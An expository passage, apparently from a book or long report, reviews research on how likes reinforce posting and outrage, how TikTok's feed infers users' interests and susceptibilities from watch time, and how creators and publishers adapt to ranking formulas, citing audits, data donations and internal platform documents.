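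This fits poorly with the comparison to food, since a hungry rat does not press less after a press has earned it a good meal. Mirea and colleagues suggest that people in the third group got too few likes, because likes reinforced posting more in people who usually received more of them. That is plausible for Twitter, since half of the Twitter users in the samples of *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) averaged only about one like per post, which gives them very little to learn from. Another possibility is that a success satisfies people for a while. Some individuals in the first two groups also posted less after a day with many likes, and Lindström and colleagues had found a cluster of users whose behaviour likes hardly affected. Likes probably reinforce posting in many people, but not in everyone who uses these platforms.

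The study is correlational because it did not assign likes or depression to people. A big news story could bring a person more likes today and give them more to say tomorrow. The study also measured depression only once. Depression might make people more responsive to likes, responding strongly to likes might worsen depression, or a third factor, such as a recent setback, might do both. The link between depression and responsiveness to likes also depends somewhat on how depression is measured. In the second group, it disappeared when the analysis used the full range of answers instead of dividing people into high and low. In the third group, a doctor's diagnosis did not reliably predict a stronger response.

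Still, the results point in the same direction in three differently built samples, one of them with an analysis planned in advance, so they are hard to dismiss. They are also surprising, because laboratory studies have generally found that people with depression respond less to rewards, and Crone and Konijn report that the brain's response to social acceptance is weaker in depressed adolescents. Mirea and colleagues suggest that laboratory rewards may matter too little to people to bring out the difference. Depressed people who keep posting on Twitter may also differ from other depressed people.

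### Habit and age

In *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, Anderson and Wood (2023) reanalysed Instagram data from the same source and found that likes sped up posting mainly among people who posted infrequently. This seems to be evidence against the idea that likes work like food pellets, since one would then expect the people who post most to be the most responsive. An obvious weakness is that someone who already posts several times a day has less room to speed up.

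Anderson and Wood tracked the Facebook posts of 121 people for a week, with assistants counting reactions roughly every 15 minutes from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. People with weak posting habits posted again sooner after a well-received post, while those with strong habits kept to their usual pace whatever the response. Yet people with strong habits rated feedback at least as important as the others did and expected it to affect them at least as much. Familiar situations seem to prompt them to post, much as such situations prompt people to check their phones.

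Turner and colleagues added habit to the reward-learning model and compared seven versions on 2,696 Twitter users. The best versions combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace, and that tendency was stronger in frequent posters. Likes may well have helped build the habit, but removing them would probably, at least at first, affect the heaviest posters least.

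Turner and colleagues also found that younger people relied more on likes and older people more on habit. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted Lindström's model to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, but learning rates varied so much within each age group that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. The method is also imprecise about individuals. When the researchers tested it on simulated people whose learning rates they knew, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true values. Averages over thousands of people can still differ reliably.

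In their experiment, the age groups differed more clearly in mood than in behaviour. Ninety-two people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40 posted memes for seven minutes and received 28 to 34 likes for each, then 6 to 18 for each over another seven minutes. After the drop, mood fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale in the younger group and by under 3 in the older group. The drop's effect on posting speed did not differ between the groups. Everyone received the higher number of likes first, so boredom may account for part of the fall in mood, though it would have to affect the younger group more to explain the gap. Lindström's model covers only posting, and a person could feel worse about a badly received post without posting more or less often.

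### What people post

Approval can also change what people post, since someone whose angry tweets do best may write more of them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained software on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognize outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were generally less political, had tweeted about a passenger being forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

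When the likes and shares on a person's outraged tweets doubled, the person expressed 2 to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how much the person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how many likes their other tweets received. It also held when the researchers accounted for events on particular days, such as a running scandal, that could increase both the likes and the outrage.

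Such a small effect might add up over time and across a network, as Brady and colleagues argue. But they also found that it was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, which limits how far it can build up in any one person. People also responded to surprise, expressing more outrage after it got more likes than it had the previous week. Getting fewer likes than usual reduced outrage only in the Kavanaugh group, perhaps because missing likes are easier to overlook than extra ones.

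Two experiments, with 120 people in each, tested cause and effect on a simulated Twitter. Participants first read twelve tweets from their supposed new network. Half of them saw a feed in which nine tweets expressed outrage, and the rest saw one in which none did. They then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice got. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes for everybody. The odds of choosing one rose by about 10% with each choice among people who had read the neutral feed, and by about 4% among those who had read the outraged feed. The outraged-feed group had less to learn, since their odds of picking outrage were already nearly five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes.

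In the second experiment, people who had read the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those. So people can also learn restraint from likes, and what they learn on a real platform depends on what the audience approves of. Participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn from likes what to post, but don't measure how inclined people are to do this when nobody has asked them to. The Twitter records suggest that they do it a little.

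In the Twitter records, people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and likes affected their outrage less. The experiment showed the same pattern after the outraged feed, since people who see outrage all day don't need likes to learn that it is acceptable.

### Adding approval and hiding it

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports the largest randomized test of extra approval, an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter raised the ranking scores of some users' tweets, so more people saw them and the tweets got more likes, retweets and replies. The researchers then tracked those users' behavior for the next two weeks.

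One additional response led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over those two weeks. Users also tweeted more and gave more likes. For the 1% of users most affected, an extra response added over two minutes of use, about 19 times the effect on the median user. These people tended to have older accounts and more connections but to use Twitter less regularly, which fits the finding that likes affect occasional posters more than habitual ones.

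The researchers used machine learning to find these users from patterns in their earlier activity. They recommend that platforms identify such users and direct extra engagement to them, and estimate that this would add more time on the platform than choosing people by how active they are. That would be an automated search for the people whom approval affects most. Minutes of use, like visits and clicks, do not show whether people are glad of the extra attention.

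The experiment does not isolate the effect of likes, because the responses also included replies and retweets, and wider exposure could have affected people in other ways. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two on forums in which extra feedback from peers had no significant effect on later activity, and one with a design like theirs in which feedback had a positive effect. In another test they describe, people who received a digital badge from the platform at first posted more but read less, and later did more of both.

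Approval probably has diminishing returns. Srinivasan (2023) ran an experiment on Reddit in which bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts. The comments led people to post more, and the size of the effect depended on the comments' quality. The first few units of attention had a large effect, and further ones quickly mattered less. A like should therefore encourage posting more when it goes to someone who usually gets none than when it is the hundredth on a popular clip.

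Instagram began the reverse experiment in 2019, hiding the total likes on other people's posts but still letting users see the likes on their own. In May 2021 it announced that some people had found this beneficial and others annoying, partly because they used the counts to see what was popular. It then made hiding the counts optional. Adam Mosseri, then the head of Instagram, said that the change had affected people's experience less than the company had expected. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues call the option an interesting step towards putting less emphasis on likes. But users in the test could still see their own likes, so it mainly removed public comparison and left the private reward in place. If the private reward matters more, the overall effect should be small, but the announcement gave no figures that would settle this.

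Visible counts also influence the people who give likes. In a field experiment on social media advertisements, Huang and Lin (*Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?*, 2025) found that showing a first like substantially increased both further likes and clicks, while additional likes had a diminishing effect on clicks. If ordinary posts work the same way, hiding the totals would also reduce the likes people receive.

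### Follower counts

Each new post starts with zero likes, but a user's follower count carries over from one post to the next and lets any visitor to their profile compare them with anyone else. This makes it more like a rank than a reward. Users have even devised a finer measure from it. Crone and Konijn mention the "cool ratio", which someone achieves by having more followers than accounts they follow.

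The effect of the number itself is hard to isolate because followers are also an audience. If the woman's count rose from 212 to 2,120, she would have higher standing, but more people would also see and like her next clip, and either change could lead her to post more. In 2013, Toubia and Stephen separated the two effects by adding fake followers to randomly chosen Twitter accounts, which raised the count without adding readers. Mummalaneni and colleagues summarize the results as showing that people posted both for the satisfaction of posting and for their image, and that image mattered more. This is the most direct evidence that the count matters as a sign of status. However, the division between satisfaction and image comes from an economic model of the users' choices, and the experiment is more than a decade old.

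The evidence is mixed on whether having many followers makes people more or less responsive to likes. In Lindström and colleagues' Instagram data, people with more followers seemed to value each additional like less, and participants in the meme experiment who reported more followers also reacted less. Yet the Twitter users who responded most strongly to extra engagement had more followers than average. The Instagram study measured the wait between posts, while the Twitter study measured time spent on the platform. Neither study changed anyone's follower count, so the differences may come from the kind of person who acquires a large following.

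### Who supplies the reward

The ranking system largely determines how many people see a post, and therefore how many can like it. If one viewer in ten likes a clip, showing it to 40 people brings 4 likes and showing it to 400 brings 40. The person who posted the clip sees only the total. If their next clip gets 40 likes instead of 4 because a change in the ranking weights showed it to more people, they may reasonably conclude that people loved it and make another like it, even though the same share of viewers liked both clips.

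Brady and colleagues argue that feeds can influence moral behaviour in this way without anyone intending it. The outrage that engagement ranking promotes also earns more likes for the people who post it. The Twitter experiment confirms an important part of this, because raising the scores of people's tweets brought them more engagement and made some of them more active. However, X's published formula has no term for how those likes will affect the person who posted.

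According to Hu, Huang and Zhang, short-video platforms often favour established stars when they distribute viewers, although most creators have few followers. A newcomer's clips may get no likes because few people saw them, and the newcomer may then stop posting.

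## How short-video feeds infer what holds each user

Most people who see a clip will not tap the heart, but the app records how long each of them watched. TikTok and similar apps can use these records to adjust a feed to someone who has never followed an account or searched for anything.

### One video at a time

A feed like X's often shows two or three posts on the screen at once. If a user stops scrolling for ten seconds, it's unclear which one she was looking at. If she doesn't react to a post, she may have disliked it or never noticed it. A short-video app fills the screen with one video and plays it immediately, so the time until the next swipe measures her response to that video alone. Every video gets a response, since even an instant swipe is informative.

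The videos are also short, averaging about 30 seconds according to *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), which notes that short videos in an endless feed give the system dense, continuous feedback. The woman at the bus stop supplied 19 measurements in ten minutes, when a single long video would have supplied one.

These measurements are noisy. People put the phone down while a video loops, or finish a video only because it lasts six seconds. The software can allow for length by comparing each viewer with others who saw the same video, and chance interruptions matter less over hundreds of videos. Even then, watch time alone does not show why someone kept watching.

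### Four full watches

Suppose that 2% of users are drawn to videos of people shouting at public meetings, like the school-board video in the woman's feed. These users watch 60% of such videos to the end, and everyone else watches 20% of them to the end, so a full watch is three times likelier from someone who is drawn to the topic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to apply to odds:

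new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if she is drawn to the topic ÷ chance of it if she is not)

The woman's odds start at 2 to 98, and each full watch multiplies them by three.

| Full watches | Odds | Probability that she is drawn to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.65 | 62% |

Four full watches of 30-second videos take two minutes and raise the estimate from 2% to about 62%. People drawn to the topic leave a video early 40% of the time and others 80%, so an early exit halves the odds that the user is drawn to it. One early exit after the four full watches would lower the estimate to 45%.

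The calculation assumes that, among people equally drawn to the topic, those who finished one such video are no likelier than the rest to finish the next. This is often false. All four videos might have the same narrator, whose voice she likes, or she might have been too bored at the bus stop to swipe. If one such cause explained all four watches, they would be no stronger evidence than a single watch, and the estimate should be only 6%. Real ranking models do not apply this formula to named topics. They learn similar patterns through embeddings, and they use other users' records in place of the 2% starting estimate.

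Even a good estimate of her interests leaves her next response uncertain. Before the four watches, the chance that she would finish another video of this kind was 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 21%. Afterwards it was 0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 45%. The chance has more than doubled, but she is still more likely than not to leave the next one unfinished.

### An audit of TikTok's app

A sock-puppet audit runs scripted accounts on a platform and records what the platform shows them. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran one on TikTok's mobile app using simulated Android phones. For each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), a new account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the resulting videos and then went through 200 videos in the For You feed. It watched those on its topic to the end and swiped past the rest within two seconds.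 ChatGPT classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and similar information, and its labels matched those of human raters about 95% of the time.

Cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking account's 200 videos, sports betting made up 44.5% of the betting account's, and fitness made up 38% of the fitness account's. Accounts that skipped every video got 8.5% cooking, 1.5% fitness and 1.5% betting. Compared with these unpersonalized feeds, cooking was about five times as common and betting about thirty times. The initial searches strongly signaled each account's interest, so these figures don't measure how quickly TikTok would detect an interest in betting from watching alone.

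The researchers then tested how a user could get rid of a topic. A fair comparison needed accounts with identical pasts, so they recorded the messages in which the app reported an account's viewing to TikTok and sent the same messages from new accounts. In a check, four copies got about as many cooking videos as the original did. In the cooking test, two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two used the "Not interested" button. These were the results over the next 200 videos:

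| Response to cooking videos | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Watching | 30.5% |
| Skipping | 16% |
| Tapping "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Accounts that tapped "Not interested" had feeds with no reliably greater share of cooking than an unpersonalized feed. These accounts were scripted to watch each cooking video before tapping the button, so the tap outweighed the watching. Kaplan and colleagues then ran the comparison five times for each topic. "Not interested" worked reliably better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, with no reliable difference in the other five. However, users have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press.

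In the last phase, some accounts that had been rejecting a topic began watching it again, while otherwise identical accounts kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that resumed watching got reliably more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
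| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Relapse" may make this sound worse than it is. Someone who avoids cooking videos during a diet and later returns to them may be pleased to see more of them in the feed. Someone trying to stop gambling would want betting videos kept out even after watching a few, but the two people's behaviour looks the same. Betting might have shown the least relapse because TikTok's rules limit gambling content, or because so few betting videos appeared that the accounts had little to resume watching. With five runs per topic, the differences between topics are only rough estimates.

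### How quickly the feed narrows

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured when a feed begins to change. The study ran 36 bots, with twelve assigned an interest in gaming, twelve in food and twelve in both. Whenever a video matched its assigned interests, a bot watched it again, liked it and followed its creator, which is a much stronger signal than watching once. Matching videos became noticeably more common after 66 videos on average for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both, and within the first 200 videos in most runs. At the woman's pace of 19 videos in ten minutes, 200 videos take less than two hours.

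Gaming made up 67% of all the videos shown to the gaming bots, and food made up 52% of those shown to the food bots. The bots with both interests treated gaming and food videos alike, but in the researchers' model of their later feeds, 49% of the videos were about gaming and only 18% about food. A feed is therefore not a reliable picture of its user's tastes, though a person with this feed might reasonably conclude that she cared more about gaming. Feeds with more videos matching the bot's interests also contained fewer hashtags that were new to that bot.

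Once the gaming bots' feeds had adjusted, the next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video. A viewer who wanted gaming videos would therefore have nearly the same chance of getting one with each swipe, whatever came before it. Gambling's random-ratio schedules also keep the chance of success constant, but at a far lower level, because a casino could not afford to let players win that often.

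### Records from real users

Bots follow scripts, so researchers have also asked people to donate the activity records that European law entitles them to download. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 9.2 million videos from 347 TikTok users. According to UW News (2024), the users' average daily time on the app rose from about 29 minutes on their first day to 50 minutes after 120 days. The share of videos they watched to the end stayed at about 45%, and they left most of the rest before the halfway point.

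If the software had kept getting better at finding videos that people would finish, the share of videos they finished should have risen. TikTok may have been improving something else, such as how long people stay in the app. The rise in daily use is also ambiguous, because people who tried TikTok and soon gave it up are unlikely to have had months of records to donate. Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, told UW News that she did not know whether people left videos unfinished because the recommendations were poor or because they had already got what they wanted.

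*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou, 2024) introduced a way to label each video as exploration or exploitation. A video counts as exploitation if it is linked to something the user has already seen, for example by its creator or hashtags. Of the first 1,000 videos TikTok showed the donors, 30% to 50% were exploitation. Following an account made its videos more likely to appear, but swiping past a video faster seemed to matter less. By contrast, the audit by Kaplan and colleagues found that skipping had a large effect. One difference is that their accounts skipped every video on the topic for 200 videos, which few real users would do.

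Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against an all-knowing feed in *Counting How the Seconds Count*. They used a model that processes pictures and sound to sort 2.65 million videos from 100 donors into 100 clusters. On a typical day, users spent about half of their watching time on five clusters, but about four of those five were no longer in the top five the next day. Over roughly six months, a user's top five clusters accounted for only 22% of their watching time. Some of this change may come from the clusters themselves, which reflect how a video looks and sounds as well as its subject. One cluster, for example, consists of people talking into microphones. A user could follow divorce stories for months while the videos moved from one cluster to another.

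Masood and colleagues also found that the 10, 50 or 100 videos after a like or share were, on average, less similar to the chosen video than the ones before it, contrary to the common belief that liking a video immediately brings more of the same. This may be because a run of similar videos puts people in the mood to like one. The finding does not contradict the audits, in which bots sent the same signal many times and the feed changed over dozens or hundreds of videos. Masood and colleagues studied single likes and shares and did not cover watch time.

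Finally, the researchers tried to predict whether a user would watch more than 10% of a video, or about three seconds of an average one. Users did so half of the time, so guessing would be right for 50% of videos. The best model was right for 70%, and for 66% when it had no information about the videos' content. TikTok can presumably do better, because it has data on how millions of other people responded to the same video. But these users still swiped away half of the videos TikTok chose for them almost immediately. As in the worked example, software can identify someone's interests quickly and still often be wrong about whether they will watch the next video.

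### How long the findings last

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, reran earlier audits in January and February 2025, more than three years after the main one, and found that they reproduced poorly. Parts of the original code were missing, TikTok's web pages had changed, and TikTok banned 20 of the new accounts during or after the study. Earlier audits had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in 2025 watching had the strongest effect. The average hashtag similarity between two accounts that behaved identically was 10%, down from 35%.

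TikTok may have changed its software in the meantime, but the comparison has a serious flaw. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' records from TikTok, the watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. Following may have seemed to have a weak effect because TikTok never registered it. The researchers also found that choosing a different measure of similarity could completely change the findings.

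Kaplan and colleagues avoided the website problem by using the app, but their audit is also a snapshot of software that changes often. Two quite different audits have found that TikTok's feed adapts strongly to consistent behaviour within a few hundred videos, so that finding is fairly reliable. The exact percentages, and the order of importance of watching, liking and following, may already be out of date.

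### Interest and susceptibility

In the worked example, "drawn to" could describe users who are interested in videos of angry meetings or users who are susceptible to them. A reporter who covers local government might watch four of them out of professional interest. A susceptible viewer might watch four at midnight and wish she had gone to bed. Their records could be identical, and the formula would then give 62% for both.

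Roesner told UW News that nobody writes code to target people vulnerable to eating disorders, and that the software just makes predictions from a large amount of data. The software would need some sign of regret in the two viewers' records to tell them apart.

In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, TikTok's feed responded strongly when an account watched a video in full and then tapped "Not interested", which is about as clear a signal as a user can give. This counts against the idea that TikTok simply ignores what people say they want. But in five of the fifteen runs, the topic came back when the account resumed watching. Someone with a weakness for betting videos would most need the earlier taps to count at that point.

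Researchers decide what a scripted account watches, so the account cannot itself be susceptible to anything. An audit can show that TikTok will send betting videos to any account that behaves in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way or whether they welcome the videos. Each account in this audit also had only one topic, which never changed. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not claim that real users would get the same results, and they accept the reports of people for whom "Not interested" did not seem to work.

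The same limit applies to *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to find out which actions, such as liking or skipping, would move TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic and mood. The automated account received about twice as much negative mental-health content as a comparison account. The software was searching for weaknesses in the feed instead of in the user. The result shows that TikTok will supply such content to an account that is trying to get it, but most people with low mood are presumably not trying to.

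### Feeds of people with eating disorders

Evidence about susceptibility has to include information about the person from outside the feed. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used diagnoses. It compared the 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, most of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The people with eating disorders received disproportionately many videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and more "toxic" videos that promote the disorders.

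In these results, people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to be shown them. They also found it substantially harder to disengage from TikTok, although they used it no more than the healthy group did. Griffiths and colleagues' 2026 review points out the gap between engagement and exposure, and suggests that the feed was responding to passive signals such as watch time. If someone lingers on dieting videos without ever liking one, her watch time is still evidence that they hold her attention, and the feed may show her more.

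This is the best published evidence that a feed can detect a user's susceptibility, but other explanations are possible. People may avoid liking dieting videos out of embarrassment, or because they believe a like will bring more. Some may have searched for the videos before the study began. One month of records cannot show whether the disorder or the videos came first. A diagnosis also doesn't show which videos a person would rather not have seen, and some people with anorexia may want dieting advice even on reflection.

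For *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (2025), Parnell, Hunt and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experience of disordered eating. Participants described seeing much more content about disordered eating after engaging with very little of it, and the researchers named two of their themes "View One, See More" and "Morbid Curiosity". Morbid curiosity is close to the definition of a susceptibility, since people who feel it often do not want what they are looking at.

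The same personalization can also help users. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports that participants felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements, but many also used social media to find body-positive messages and practical support. Videos about recovery sometimes led to harmful comparisons as well. These accounts rely on memory and come from people who agreed to discuss the subject, so they cannot show how common such feeds are.

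The evidence is also stronger for immediate harm than for long-term harm. According to the 2026 review, experiments have found that young women feel less satisfied with their bodies after watching dieting, appearance-focused or pro-anorexia videos from TikTok. It is still unclear whether continued use makes eating disorders worse, because few studies have followed people over time and those had weak designs.

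### TikTok's internal documents

A platform can study these matters far better than outsiders can, because it has every user's records and can run experiments. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported on internal TikTok communications that had become public for the first time, through an investigation by 14 state attorneys general. According to the article, the company's own research supported many of the concerns about child safety.

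The most detailed internal evidence on low mood comes from a March 2023 document that TikTok handed over in litigation and that is still under court seal. Bloomberg reported its contents in August 2026. According to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026), TikTok had built a safeguard to break up concentrations of harmful content in people's feeds, but withheld it from a random 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

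One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022, less than a month after TikTok's software had assigned him to this group. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. By the company's count, 73% were about sadness, mental-health problems or similar subjects but stayed within its rules, and nearly 10% broke those rules. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was deeply committed to users' safety and that it proactively removes content that violates its guidelines. Such removals would not have affected the 73%, where the worry is about seeing so many of these videos.

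These figures describe a single account, which TikTok examined because of a boy's death and after questions from journalists. They cannot show how common such feeds were or whether the videos caused his death. The safeguard is better evidence about feeds in general, because TikTok is unlikely to have built it unless its ranking sometimes produced such concentrations.

Withholding a new feature from a random group is a standard form of A/B test. Two US senators called this one "depraved" because the feature was a safety measure and the group included children. Still, because TikTok assigned the safeguard at random, comparing the two groups could show how much more dark content the ranking put in people's feeds without it and, with surveys, whether those people felt worse. Audits and donated records cannot answer these questions. According to the document, TikTok designed the test to measure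 how much people used the app.

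## How creators adapt to what the ranking rewards

A ranking model chooses among existing posts, so TikTok can send someone dieting or betting videos only if creators have made them. Creators are the people and organizations that make posts in the hope of reaching an audience. Like ordinary users, they learn from likes, but many also study detailed statistics on each post and use them to decide what to make next. Their trial and error amounts to a second search, for posts that the ranking model will show widely.

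### From one clip to a trend

Suppose the man who restores axes usually opens his clips with a rusty axe, but opens a few with the finished axe slicing through paper. More viewers keep watching the clips that open with the slicing, so the ranking model shows those clips to more people. He sees this in his statistics and opens his clips that way from then on. Other restorers see his successful clips and copy the opening.

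Such a habit can spread quickly, even if no creator knows why it works. Suppose that 10% of restoration clips open with the paper, that each of these clips gets twice as many views as one that doesn't, and that creators copy openings in proportion to the views they get. The odds that a clip opens this way start at 1 to 9 and double with each round of copying. After four rounds they are 16 to 9, which means 64% of clips open with the paper.

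Creators' adaptation, like natural selection, depends on variation, copying and differences in success, but creators differ from genes in several ways. They think about an audience before they post, so their variations are not random. They can copy anyone within hours, and they can read a platform's announcements about what it will favour. A creator who finds by accident that an opening works can form a theory about why and use it to design the next clip. Some creators also care about things other than reach and will accept a smaller audience.

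A feed can become angrier even if no individual creator does. If calm posts get few viewers, the people who make them may give up, and the remaining posts will be angrier on average.

### Upworthy's headline tests

The news site Upworthy, launched in 2012, made this kind of trial and error routine. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) started with 22,743 of these trials from 2013 to 2015 and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines, with about four headlines each. All the headlines in a trial described the same story, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

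On average, visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw. In a headline of typical length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise a rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

An editor could not have noticed the effect of a negative word in a single test. The average headline got about 3,800 showings and 52 clicks, and a negative word added roughly one click, while chance often moves a count of 52 up or down by seven. But if Upworthy kept the winner of every test, the headlines it published would have been slightly more negative on average than the full set its editors wrote, even if nobody had detected the pattern. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, and its editors did use slightly more positive words than negative ones.

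The choice of headline could affect clicks far more than a single word did. For a story about rape at work, a headline that stated the subject had a click rate of 0.92%, while one that appealed to readers who support the troops without stating the subject had a rate of 0.21%. The more negative headline was also more informative, so a preference for negative headlines is not always a weakness for clickbait.

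Robertson and colleagues found that sad words in headlines increased clicks, while fearful and moral language reduced them. Anger had no clear effect, though the researchers had expected both anger and fear to attract clicks. Earlier research had linked those two emotions to sharing. The researchers point out that people click in private but share in public, where they also consider their reputation and their group. A site that selects headlines by clicks could therefore end up with different ones from a site that selects by shares, even if the same editors write for both.

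Click rates fell considerably over the period, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. The axe restorer's advantage would probably shrink in the same way once most clips opened with paper.

### Title and thumbnail tests on YouTube

YouTube now runs such tests for its creators. It began letting them compare thumbnails in 2023, and YouTube (2025) reported that they had used the feature more than 15 million times. It added titles in December 2025. According to PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails* (2025), a creator can enter up to three versions for a long video. YouTube shows them equally often for up to two weeks, then applies the one with the most watch time per showing.

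YouTube compares video titles by watch time. Suppose 6% of people who see title A click on it and watch for one minute on average, while 4% click on title B and watch for three minutes. Title A brings in 3.6 seconds of watching per impression and title B brings in 7.2, so B wins YouTube's test, although A would win a test based on clicks. Google's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that a good title helps viewers avoid wasting time on the wrong videos. Watch time does penalize misleading titles, but it is still a proxy, because a title could also win by attracting people who find it hard to stop watching.

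Many tests have no clear winner, because the versions perform about equally well or too few people see the video. Popular channels can therefore learn more from this feature than small ones. YouTube also offers a tool that suggests nine video ideas at a time and uses data on audience behaviour to explain why they might work.

### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-documented case of creators responding to a new ranking formula began in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that Facebook would favour posts from friends and family and posts that led to conversations. It would show fewer posts from publishers and businesses, especially those that people did not comment on, and would keep demoting posts that begged for comments. Facebook also told publishers that comments, shares and messages would count for more than likes and reactions, in a message reproduced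 in Digiday's *‘This change will take some time to figure out’*. Publishers therefore knew much of the new rule before they had seen any results.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported the points Facebook used to measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. A post with 100 likes and 100 significant comments would earn 3,100 points, compared with 1,000 for a post with 1,000 likes. None of the listed values depends on whether a comment is friendly or hostile.

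Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The documents show that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. In tests in August 2018, people did spend less time on the platform, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved.

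That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. BuzzFeed's list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates* reports that Facebook had instead told newsrooms to thank people for their comments and answer their questions.

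Political parties gave similar accounts. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works".

Facebook's data scientists concluded that the emphasis on reshares had made angry voices more prominent, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Staff also found a benefit, since people considered posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances.

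### How far the parties and publishers adapted

The parties' own statements are not enough to show that Facebook's 2018 ranking change made them more negative. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) included an independent analysis of Polish parties' posts by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the claim that the rewards changed, but the parties' responses were less consistent. Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power. Law and Justice, then in government, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Being in opposition may explain a party's tone better than Facebook's formula does. But Batorski examined only official pages, and parties may have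 left their harshest attacks to other accounts.

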